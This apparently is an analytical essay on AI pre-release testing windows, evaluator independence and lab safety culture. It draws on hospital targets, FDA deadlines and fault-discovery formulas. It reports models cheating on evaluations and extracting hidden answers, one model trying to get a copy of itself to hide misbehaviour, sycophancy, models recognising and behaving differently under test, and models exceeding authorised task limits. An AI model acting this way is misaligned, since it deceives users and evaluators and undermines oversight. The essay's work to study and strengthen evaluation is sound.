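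The target raised admissions to hospital wards by about 12%, but the researchers found no significant increase in inpatient procedures or length of stay. They concluded that many of the extra admissions were placeholders made to stop the clock. These admissions raised government spending on inpatient care by about 5%.

Even so, the target cut waits by an average of 21 minutes for the patients it affected, and their deaths within 30 days fell by 14%, or about 0.4 percentage points. Their deaths within a year fell by 3%. Gruber and colleagues then asked whether faster treatment or the extra admissions had saved lives. Among patients with more serious conditions, waits fell further and more lives were saved, though admissions rose no more than for other patients. When wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer extra admissions, but the effect on deaths was about the same. Both patterns suggest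 that faster treatment saved the lives.

This is an estimate, because nobody had collected systematic data before the target began. The researchers estimated what waits would have been without the target by fitting a curve to patients who left before three hours or after 6 hours 40 minutes, then using it to fill in the gap. That assumes the target didn't affect those patients, and that the patients staff hurried were similar to the ones they didn't. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would if anything make the estimate of lives saved too low. The method also leaves out changes hospitals made when the target arrived, such as hiring staff and installing computers to track waits.

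Other research supports a benefit from shorter waits, though less directly. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* reports an observational study that found one extra death for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours for a bed. Boyle and Mason (2014), citing a review, note that most evaluations of the target itself were weaker, either qualitative or simple before-and-after comparisons.

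Hospitals gamed the target and it still saved lives. Waiting is itself dangerous for a sick person, so even a hospital that cared only about the target helped patients whenever it shortened their waits. This doesn't show that a minimum testing time would also do good despite some gaming, because a day of testing time protects nobody unless someone uses it. A closer parallel would be a target for how long doctors spend with each patient, which a doctor could meet by talking slowly, without giving better care.

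Gaming would also be harder to detect at AI labs. Gruber and colleagues could see the spike because they had millions of visits. Developers release a few dozen major models a year, so a cluster at 20 business days would take years to show. METR's window for GPT-5 was exactly 20 business days, but nobody could tell from that one case whether OpenAI was aiming for the number.

Bevan and Hood list four things that can be true when an organisation reports that it has met a target, and argue that neither the government nor the public can tell them apart. Applied to a developer that reports 20 business days of outside testing, they are:

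- The testing was good, including the parts that nobody measures.
- The outside evaluators had their 20 days, but other testing suffered. In Bristol, eye clinics met a target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 people are thought to have lost their sight.
- The days were real but missed the point, perhaps because the evaluator had the final checkpoint for only two of them.
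- The days did not happen as reported.

### Who approves the evaluator's report

Outside evaluators are the obvious choice to tell these cases apart, but developers have some control over what they publish. METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information under a non-disclosure agreement. The same note appears on METR's report about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

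METR says in a footnote that it understood OpenAI was checking its report only for confidential material, and that it changed none of its conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result. METR thinks it reasonable for developers to check such reports for accidental leaks. It was free to publish anything that rested only on public information, but OpenAI still had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information.

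The post's contents support METR, since they include findings that a communications team trying to protect the product would presumably have removed first. The post reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard software, and that in one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer. It also mentions incidents at OpenAI in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

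A lab's approval of a report could still affect the testing dates in it without changing its conclusions. METR's Lucas Sato listed in an online comment what had been removed from the public report on GPT-5: details of a checklist that OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and "some additional context around the interim report" of 1 August. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and there is no reason to doubt him. But the six days of decision time for GPT-5 are counted from that interim report, and the missing context might have shown how complete the interim report was.

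Evaluators depend on developers for access to the next model, so one that complains about a rushed three-day test might worry about being left out next time. Even METR, which takes no payment, needs this access. It complained about its o3 testing anyway and went on to test GPT-5, which is reassuring about METR, but a smaller group with one client might be more cautious about complaining.

Evaluators can negotiate better terms. For its 2026 Frontier Risk Report, METR reached agreements that gave Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI no right to approve the industry-wide publication, which METR called a meaningful improvement. Each company still received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR made public. A similar agreement could state that the evaluator may always publish when it got access, when it was testing and when it delivered its results, whatever else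 stays confidential.

### Making the number harder to game

If evaluators published their own testing dates, developers could no longer choose how to describe the evaluators' work. The dates would still cover only the evaluators' part of the testing, and evaluators might define the start differently. For example, one could count from the first email containing a password and another from the first successful test.

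Publishing a hash of each tested checkpoint, an idea annawang has proposed in a stricter form, would expose the use of early checkpoints in testing. But comparing hashes shows only whether two files differ, not by how much. Compressing a model so that it costs less to run changes every hash and may hardly change its behaviour. A developer can also change a model's behaviour without changing the hash of its weights, by weakening a safeguard or rewriting the model's instructions. Models also change after release. OpenAI notes in its GPT-5 system card that its comparison scores for live models such as o3 come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the scores at launch. A hash from launch day would soon stop matching the model in use.

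Developers could therefore run the same short set of tests on both the evaluated and the released versions and publish the two scores. This would show how far the versions differ in ability, which a hash cannot, but only if the tests can detect a difference. Both versions may score close to 100% on an easy test, and the uncertainty may be too large on a hard one. With a range as wide as METR's for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, one checkpoint could be twice as capable as another and the results might not show it. The developer would also choose the tests, unless the evaluator did.

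Evaluators have started asking developers for written answers about facts that only the developer knows. OpenAI's answers to the checklist for GPT-5 gave METR more confidence that its measurements were not misleading. A developer could answer similar questions about checkpoints, such as whether a more capable one existed when it sent the evaluator an older one. A company takes a greater risk by giving a false written answer than by staying vague or silent. But evaluators still have to rely on the company's word, and the public can't read all the questions OpenAI was asked about GPT-5.

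Reporting person-hours and repeat runs alongside the number of days would expose idle access, since twenty business days could include 30 hours of work or 900. McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard already includes the number of runs and the exact version of the model. Hours can also mislead. An evaluator with good automated tests may need few of them, while a tired team can work many hours and check little. If hours became the target, a developer could hire many inexperienced testers to raise the total. The number of repeat runs is easy to inflate because a computer can run a simple test a thousand times overnight.

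Using several measures together makes gaming harder, because improving one figure often worsens another. Giving testers an early checkpoint lengthens the testing window but widens the gap between the tested and released versions. Giving them access while they are idle adds days but lowers the hours worked per day. Campbell expected that several imperfect indicators would help, though he noted that an earlier writer on performance measures had doubted it. But a company with six figures to choose from can publish only the best two.

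To reduce gaming of the hospital targets, Bevan and Hood proposed making assessment less predictable and having an independent body audit the data. They preferred inspectors' visits to statistical checks because visits had uncovered the gaming. An auditor of AI labs could pick releases at random after launch and examine the access logs, the messages between developer and evaluator, and the dates on the results. It wouldn't need to examine every release, because if each had a one-in-four chance of selection, a developer that misreported eight in a row would have about a 10% chance of avoiding an audit on all of them. The auditor would need a legal right to see those records, since otherwise a developer that had misreported could refuse access.

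## Does less testing time mean more missed problems?

An auditor could use access logs to confirm that testers worked for 20 days, but not that 20 days was enough. Critics of short testing expect testers with less time to miss more problems. Defenders reply that automation lets testers find as many problems in fewer days. One formula can express both positions.

### Days of testing and speed of discovery

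Suppose a new model has a dangerous fault, and testers have the same chance of finding it on every day of testing. If they would need T days on average, their chance of finding it within t days is:

chance of discovery = 1 − exp(−t/T)

The last term, exp(−t/T), is the chance that the fault is still hidden after t days. It starts at 1 and falls by the same proportion each day. The table compares a fault that takes 60 days to find on average with the same fault once tools are ten times faster.

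| Days of testing | Chance of discovery, T = 60 days | Chance of discovery, T = 6 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11% | 69% |
| 28 | 37% | 99% |
| 180 | 95% | Almost 100% |

The chance of finding a fault depends only on the ratio of testing time, t, to the average time needed to find it, T. If a developer cut testing from 180 days to 7, T would have to fall from 60 days to about 2.3 to keep the chance at 95%. If tools were only ten times faster, T would be 6 days and the chance would drop to 69%. But if the developer had cut testing from 28 days to 7, the same tenfold speedup would raise the chance from 37% to 69%. Critics and defenders can therefore agree that testing got shorter and tools got faster, but disagree about whether T fell as fast as t, and so about whether releases became riskier.

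No developer appears to have published an estimate of T. The 60 days in the table roughly match one person's recollection that GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered two months into testing, but a single discovery doesn't give a reliable estimate of an average. If testers found one fault on day 60, the 95% confidence range for T would run from 16 days to more than six years.

Some faults are also much easier to find than others. After a week of testing, an eighth day adds about 5 percentage points to the chance of finding a fault with a T of 7 days. It adds only about a tenth of a point if T is 700 days, because the fault will probably stay hidden either way, and even less if T is one day, because testers have almost certainly found the fault already. Extra days help most with faults of moderate difficulty, so the effect of a cut depends on how many of those the model has.

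Developers can also lower T by giving evaluators deeper access. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who can see a model's internal state red-team it more effectively than those who only send it requests. Access to the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words makes results less noisy, so evaluators may need fewer runs.

### Faults that more days would not find

The formula assumes that every fault will turn up eventually. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives reasons to doubt this. When a model fails a test, that is only weak evidence that it lacks the ability, because testers have no principled way to know whether they brought out its best performance. The paper treats this as a fundamental limit that more thorough testing can't overcome.

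A model may also learn a skill it lacks from material it reads during a task, so it could fail a test of each step in an attack and still carry out the whole attack. This limit on testing matters less for misuse, where testers only have to match what human users could get out of the model. But a misaligned model acting on its own might use abilities no tester had found.

One way to correct the formula is to multiply it by the share of faults that the available tests could detect. If that share is one half, 180 days of testing with a T of 60 has about a 48% chance of finding a given fault, instead of 95%. Doubling the testing to 360 days raises the chance only to 50%.

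Software testers have a similar problem with fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see what breaks. A long search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the program is sound. *STADS* (2018) uses a method from ecology, where it helps estimate how many species remain unseen, to estimate the chance that the next input will reveal something new. A standard estimate is the number of things seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs so far. If 10,000 inputs had produced 20 kinds of fault that appeared only once, the next input would have about a 0.2% chance of revealing a new kind.

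An AI evaluator could use a similar estimate to decide when to stop testing, instead of testing for a fixed number of days. But the method covers only faults that the tests can detect, and it works badly if testers keep changing their approach.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, used a similar exponential formula to study gaps in the tests. They replaced days with a scale of danger from 0 to 10 and set the threshold for an unacceptable model at 5. In their illustration, tests with fairly low but uniform sensitivity across the scale had slightly under a 10% chance of never detecting that models had crossed the threshold. When they cut the sensitivity sharply above level 6, as might happen if evaluators lacked the resources to build harder tests, that chance rose to 40%.

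Tests that were four times as sensitive below level 6 kept the chance of missing the crossing at about 10%, even with the same gap above that level. But when Bova and colleagues moved the threshold into the poorly tested range, both sets of tests missed the crossing more than 80% of the time. The numbers are invented, but they help explain why two evaluators with equal time could get very different results. Running the old tests for another week would do little to close such a gap, but using that time to build harder ones might help a lot.

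When METR counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success, the model's estimated time horizon exceeded the range METR considers reliable for its test, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). Running the same tasks for another month would not extend that range.

### What a few days of work did for o1-preview

Testers also learn as they go, so the chance of finding a fault isn't the same every day. Setup time makes short testing worse than the simple formula suggests. Suppose a team needs 5 days to get a model working properly in its test software and then takes 10 days on average to find a given fault. It has an 18% chance of finding the fault within 7 days and a 59% chance within 14. Without the setup time, those chances would be 50% and 75%.

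METR tested o1-preview for six days in September 2024. It found that o1-preview and o1-mini did not exceed the best public model it had already evaluated, but it could not confidently set an upper limit on their capabilities. Small changes to the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

METR calls a failure "spurious" when it seems to come from something incidental, such as confusion about the format for using a tool, rather than a lack of ability. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) makes the same criticism of benchmarks in general, saying that a low score may reflect the test environment as much as the model.

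By one estimate, about 70% of the failures in METR's tests of the o1 models were spurious. A METR researcher cautioned that the category was broad and that, with earlier models, about half of such failures could be fixed with a little effort. If both figures held for a model that failed 60 of 100 tasks, 42 of the failures would be spurious, and 21 of those would be easy to fix. Fixing those 21 would raise the score from 40 to as much as 61.

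The researcher also said that a few days of human effort had substantially improved o1-preview's performance as an agent. After the release, better scaffolds improved its coding further. This is good evidence that an evaluator with more time would have reported higher capabilities, but it doesn't show that o1-preview had crossed a danger threshold. The later gains also came partly from new software that METR might not have built even with another month.

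In its guidelines, METR hopes that a small team, once set up and experienced, can do adequate elicitation within a month. AEF-1, the standard for external evaluations, treats at least 20 business days as "often necessary" for substantially novel systems, miclchen reports. Both figures are several times longer than METR had with o1-preview, but they are experts' judgments, not measurements of how many problems testers find over time.

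According to METR's guidelines, finding and correcting a model's incidental failures takes a lot of labour, so automation that only runs more attempts would not shorten this work much. AI agents that can repair test software might shorten it more, and Anthropic already used Claude Opus 4.6 for such repairs in early 2026.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually open account of what the company checked before the launch and why the checks failed.

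| Check | Result | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good | No test used in launch decisions tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said the model felt "slightly off" | They worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Did not stop the launch | They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |
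| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Ratings and usage figures didn't capture the problem |

OpenAI had added a new reward to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped make the model too agreeable. It then judged the trial partly by the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to please users was likely to do well on those ratings, however long the trial ran.

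OpenAI had also tested several changes separately before combining them. Each looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. A developer that mostly tests changes separately could miss this kind of fault even with plenty of testing time.

The public found the problem quickly. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday, and by Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some of them presumably noticed the flattery within minutes.

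OpenAI gives no testing dates for the update, so outsiders can't tell whether the testing was short. More days of the same automated tests would not have helped, because none of them measured the fault. More time with the expert testers might have helped, if they had used it to work out what felt wrong and write a test for it.

But OpenAI had the testers' warning before the launch. It chose to rely on the good results from the tests and the user trial over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call". Bova and colleagues list a similar danger, in which people dismiss early warnings as false alarms and then put their effort into justifying the dismissal. They consider it common when a deadline is close. OpenAI's account mentions no deadline, so the company may have made this mistake without being rushed.

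The case also weakens the argument that small updates need little testing. OpenAI had expected this update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. Afterwards it concluded that no launch is really small. It added sycophancy tests to its launch process, promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, and planned an early trial for users willing to give direct feedback.

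### Other faults that appeared later

Wider use also exposed the behaviours that Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview had missed, and more calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 than OpenAI's simulation had predicted. A longer review might have caught some of the Mythos Preview behaviours, but real use of both models also involved situations that the tests had not reproduced. Another week of testing would have helped most if it had covered more of those situations.

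Some faults are so rare that they may not appear until a model has answered billions of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to forecast these faults from far fewer test requests. They measured how likely each test request was to produce a chosen bad behaviour, such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest likelihood they saw rose predictably as they tried more requests, so they could extend the trend to larger numbers of requests.

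In one study, forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many requests as had been tested. On that basis, 10,000 test requests could give some warning of what would happen over 10 million. This supports the view that better methods can replace some testing time. However, testers must first choose which behaviour to look for, and OpenAI's launch tests had not included sycophancy.

In all these cases, the extra time came with something else, such as more users or new software. A cleaner experiment would give two equally skilled teams the same checkpoint, one for a week and the other for a month, and compare what they found. No evaluator appears to have published such an experiment.

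### When the model recognises the test

Test awareness can raise T even while testers' tools improve. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, testers learn about its faults only from the runs in which it doesn't. Suppose the model recognises a share *a* of the tests. The mean time to discovery then becomes:

T ÷ (1 − a)

For a fault with a T of 10 days, testers would normally have a 50% chance of finding it in a week. If the model recognises 90% of the tests, T rises to 100 days and the chance falls to 7%. With 28 days of testing, the chance would be 24% instead of the normal 94%. If the model recognises every test, running the same tests for longer won't help, and testers have to build more realistic ones.

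Apollo Research's preliminary testing of Claude Opus 4.6 found no "egregious misalignment", according to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (2026). But *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical commentary, explains that the model was too aware of being tested for Apollo to get meaningful results. Given this, Apollo decided to give no formal assessment rather than spend a long time developing new experiments.

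The commentary complains that Anthropic treated Apollo's decision not to give a conclusion as a minor procedural detail. The complaint seems fair, because Apollo could have reported that it had tested the model and found nothing seriously wrong, which would have reassured many readers. It instead made clear that its evidence was too weak to support a conclusion either way.

Testers also struggle to measure test awareness. The simplest method is to count how often a model says it may be in a test. Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on Anthropic's version of this measure. But *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes a passage in which Anthropic reports signs that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without saying so. The commentary predicts that later Opus models will recognise tests more often and mention it less, which would improve their scores on this measure even as their test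 awareness increased.

Anthropic nevertheless considered Opus 4.6 "very unlikely" to be able to hide misaligned goals from its assessment, according to a March review by METR (2026). Anthropic's evidence came from simulated scenarios, outside testing, studies of the model's internal workings, and monitoring of real use by staff and pilot customers. Monitoring and studies of the model's internal workings depend less on fooling the model. However, developers need time to collect enough data from real use, and the model may still notice that it is being monitored.

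### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Researchers have studied the effect of time pressure on safety decisions more systematically in medicine. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must meet deadlines for deciding whether to approve their drugs. Before the law, the FDA had no such deadlines. Since 1997, the deadline has been ten months for most drugs and six months for especially important ones.

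In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Of these drugs, 14% left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most severe label, compared with 3% of the others.

The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. An FDA official added that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, which would make those drugs an odd group to single out.

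Carpenter admitted that the study had left out four or five black box warnings, though he said the FDA's records had missed many too. For approvals from 1993 to 2005, KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives corrected rates of 15% for 88 drugs approved near deadlines and 5% for 226 others.

Those percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. A simple statistical test suggests that a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. But a dispute over a handful of warnings was important because, if five of the 13 drugs had been counted in error, the first group's rate would drop to 9% and chance could reasonably explain the gap.

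Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, used a longer sample, also counted safety alerts, and again found more problems among drugs approved just before deadlines. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the study contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected the data and added those explanations, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency's critics might discount his view, but he objected to specific data and methods.

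Another possible explanation is that drugs with worrying trial results take longer to review, so they are approved closer to the deadline. These drugs would then have more safety problems later even if the deadline did no harm.

Evidence from informal deadlines makes this explanation less likely to be complete. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these periods had significantly more adverse effects, including deaths, and the link was strongest for the most rushed approvals. How hard a drug is to review shouldn't depend on the calendar, though regulators may still choose which cases to rush before a holiday.

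Even if the link is real, it concerns decisions made to meet a deadline rather than the length of the review. A drug approved in the last week before a ten-month deadline had a longer review than one approved after six months. The drug companies had also finished the main clinical trials, the closest equivalent to testing an AI model, before the FDA began its review.

Carpenter and colleagues suggest that deadlines cause harm in the final stages of a drug's review, when officials have too little time for discussion, warning labels and plans for managing risks. The equivalent for an AI model would be too little time to decide on its release and finish its safeguards. The closest match is GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, when the date was fixed and testing was still unfinished. If the drug finding applies to AI, testing a model for 28 days before a launch that managers refuse to move could be riskier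 than testing it for ten days before one they are willing to delay.

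## Can outsiders tell weakening safety culture from better tools?

Outsiders usually see only that testing took fewer days, and seldom learn whether managers were willing to delay a launch. Testing time would shrink if a developer cared less about safety, but also if it found faster ways to test. Both could happen at once if a developer built better tools and used all the time they saved to launch sooner.

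Outsiders can't tell from the length of testing alone whether a lab's safety culture has weakened or its tools have improved. Other facts that occasionally become public can help distinguish the two, such as whether a bad test result has ever delayed a launch.

### What each explanation predicts

The table treats each explanation as if it were the only one at work.

| What outsiders may see | If culture is weakening | If only the tools have improved | Do the predictions differ? |
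|---|---|---|---|
| Length of testing | Shorter | Shorter | No |
| Breadth of tests | Slow tests disappear without replacement | Testers replace old tests and add new ones | Yes |
| Reruns | Testers skip them when the checkpoint changes | Testers do more of them, because they cost little | Yes |
| Decision time | Shrinks along with testing | Stays the same or grows, because results arrive sooner | Yes |
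| Evaluators' complaints | More complaints about time | Fewer | Partly |
| Depth of access | Stays shallow or gets shallower | No firm prediction | Partly |
| Safety staffing | Falls as people leave | May also fall, because routine tests need fewer people | Hardly |
| Response to bad results | The launch date holds | The launch date moves | Yes |

Decision time is probably the best of these measures. Better tools make tests run faster, but people still have to read the results, argue about them and decide. A developer whose tools have improved has no obvious reason to give its leaders less time for that. Exact figures are public for only two releases, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which is too few to show a trend.

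Outside evaluators' complaints about short testing time are hard to interpret. An evaluator's tools may have improved less than the developer's, so the evaluator could run short of time even at a careful company. An evaluator may also keep quiet about a lack of time to protect its access to the next model.

Staff departures are a weak sign of a weakening safety culture because people leave for many reasons. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, answered that he believed the company was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Both men consider the danger serious, but they disagree about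 whether the company is behaving responsibly. Neither statement covers how Anthropic tests its models.

### Tests, reruns and moving thresholds

The breadth of testing and the reruns described in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 mostly fit the better-tools explanation. Anthropic retired one hacking benchmark because its models had become too good for it to be useful, and reported results on another with 869 real vulnerabilities. It also revised a test in which an automated attacker tries to get past a model's safeguards, removing two tasks that no longer worked and adding seven. It ran the new version eight times on each of four models, three of them older. A team cutting corners would be unlikely to retest older models.

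However, Anthropic also stopped running some of its automated tests of AI research ability, because recent models had beaten the best human scores. It relied most on its staff's experience of using the model. Dropping a test that every new model passes loses little information, but a company that wanted fewer obstacles could drop the same test and give the same reason. Anthropic did keep a newer test based on real problems its engineers had solved. It expects a model that could replace its research staff to score at least 85% on this test, and outsiders can hold the company to that figure.

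Numbers like that are useful because a company can't easily reinterpret them after seeing the result. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that its November model had not crossed the next biological threshold, but complained that nobody had explained what higher score would have crossed it. A developer could run more tests every year and still have a weak safety culture if no result would change its decision.

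Labs can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Changing a threshold as models approach it could mean the company has weakened its commitment, or that it now understands the danger better. To tell which, outsiders would need to see how the same model fared under the old wording and the new.

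In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic writes that its alignment evidence was somewhat weaker than it had been for Mythos 5 in August, because the newer model had seen less internal use. This disclosure is a modest point in Anthropic's favour, since a company trying to hide a rushed launch would have little reason to volunteer it. Anthropic released the model anyway, judging that the difference didn't significantly change its confidence.

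### When a bad result delays a launch

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest thing to a direct test of the last row in the table. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal, which Reuters cited, described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

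OpenAI refused to move GPT-4o's launch date in 2024, but it did move this one. That counts against the view that OpenAI always puts launch dates first, though one delay can't show how often it does.

OpenAI's decision to hold back the model is also only weak evidence of a healthy culture. Suppose a company with a healthy culture would hold back a model after such results 90% of the time, and a company with a weak one 50% of the time. Someone who started with even odds should then raise the chance that OpenAI's culture is healthy to 64%. If OpenAI had launched anyway, the same assumptions would have cut that chance to 17%. A hold changes the odds much less than a launch would have, because even a company with a weak culture sometimes has good reasons to hold a model back.

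In this case there were commercial reasons for the delay. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a worse product, and customers would notice. OpenAI also had new models to sell. According to Jones, it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on 22 September. A delay would be better evidence if it were over something most customers would never notice, such as skill at designing biological weapons, and if the company had nothing else to launch at the time.

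OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. Release dates are only a rough check on this claim. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to trusted partners 57 to 64 days after GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra followed 69 days later. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, 59 to 88 days after GPT-6 Astra. These gaps show little slowing. But if GPT-6.1 Astra had come out in October, it would have followed GPT-6 Astra by 28 to 58 days, so the requirements may have kept releases from speeding up.

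On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. The stated reason for the pause is the general pace of development, so unless a failed test also contributed, the pause doesn't show how Anthropic responds to bad results.

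The pause came three weeks after the launch announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so at first it cost the company little. It also covers only general release, so staff could still use newer models, though they had to wait 14 days before using them for capability research. The pause will be stronger evidence of Anthropic's priorities if it stays in place after a rival releases a better model. Delaying a training run probably costs more, because it also delays the model Anthropic would sell later.

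Companies that expect regulation have a reason to show restraint before it arrives, and both companies acted in a turbulent year. OpenAI's hold became public during an 11-day pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, which it had begun after a research model gained limited internet access. Coxon's resignation had drawn attention to both companies, and a British MP was preparing a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI in Britain. On 9 October, President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

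A company that becomes more careful after an incident may be doing what a good safety culture requires, but it may also become less careful again once attention fades. Outsiders could therefore learn more from what OpenAI and Anthropic do after a year without incidents than from what they did in the autumn of 2026.

### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the UK institute

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without testing by UK AISI. Later reports suggested that this was because of pressure from the US government. Before those reports, it could have looked as though Anthropic had dropped an inconvenient tester.

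That government was already involved in deciding who could use Anthropic's models. In June, it had used export restrictions to temporarily keep foreign users from accessing Mythos 5 and Fable 5. By July, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

UK AISI had also just published unwelcome findings about the previous model, Mythos 5. On 4 August, it reported that the model had gone beyond the limits of a hacking exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately left internet access on, which was their standard practice then but no longer is. The model also ran without the hacking safeguards used in public versions.

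Four weeks later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. The company wrote that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. This doesn't directly explain why British testers had not seen the model before the launch.

The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to UK AISI, and other outlets reported it on 9 September. Jones quotes the Cabinet Office as saying the institute was still working closely with Anthropic. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that others in Britain feared that only Washington would end up reviewing frontier models.

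Politico revealed on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Its sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). A British official confirmed the request the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and its stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic declined to comment.

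On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. A day later, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said UK AISI would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Asked whether this would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Testing appears to have resumed quickly, since Mowshowitz's review of the November system card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on UK AISI's tests.

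This sequence makes the White House a likely cause of the missing test but doesn't prove it was. Politico reported the request more than three weeks after the launch, and it's unclear from the published accounts whether the White House had made it by 1 September. The senior official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", which would mean the request came earlier. Yet UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. American officials may have finished with OpenAI's model sooner, or the policy may have been less consistent than the official suggested.

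Anthropic may also have been reluctant to hand over another model after the August incident, though no public evidence supports this. In October the company published its analysis of the incident alongside an independent report, which would be strange if it were trying to avoid the tester.

Government pressure explains who lost access better than a rushed launch does. Anthropic gave METR, an American organisation, ten business days with Mythos 5.1, with access to its visible reasoning. If the company had run short of time, METR would probably have lost days too. Kelly reports that the White House's request also covered the models that Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September. A decline in one company's safety culture wouldn't explain why British testers lost access to two companies' models at once.

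Even so, government pressure doesn't rule out a weakening safety culture. The White House reportedly asked for American tests to come first, but did not ask the companies to exclude the British permanently. Anthropic could in principle have delayed the launch until UK AISI had done its tests. Outsiders don't know whether it considered this, or whether American officials would have agreed to a date.

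A record of testing windows should include the reason for any window of zero length and who made the decision, where either is public. Otherwise, a reader could take the result of a diplomatic dispute as evidence about a company's attitude to safety. A reader could also mistake a delay imposed by a government for the developer's own caution.

### A study that could separate the explanations

Outsiders could start with published documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the transparency and verifiability of that card with those of four earlier Anthropic cards and cards from OpenAI and Google. Researchers could extend this method to the measures in the table by recording which tests a developer dropped, which it reran, and whether it had named a stopping score in advance. But a company can improve its reports without improving its tests,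 so a study would also need records that developers rarely publish.

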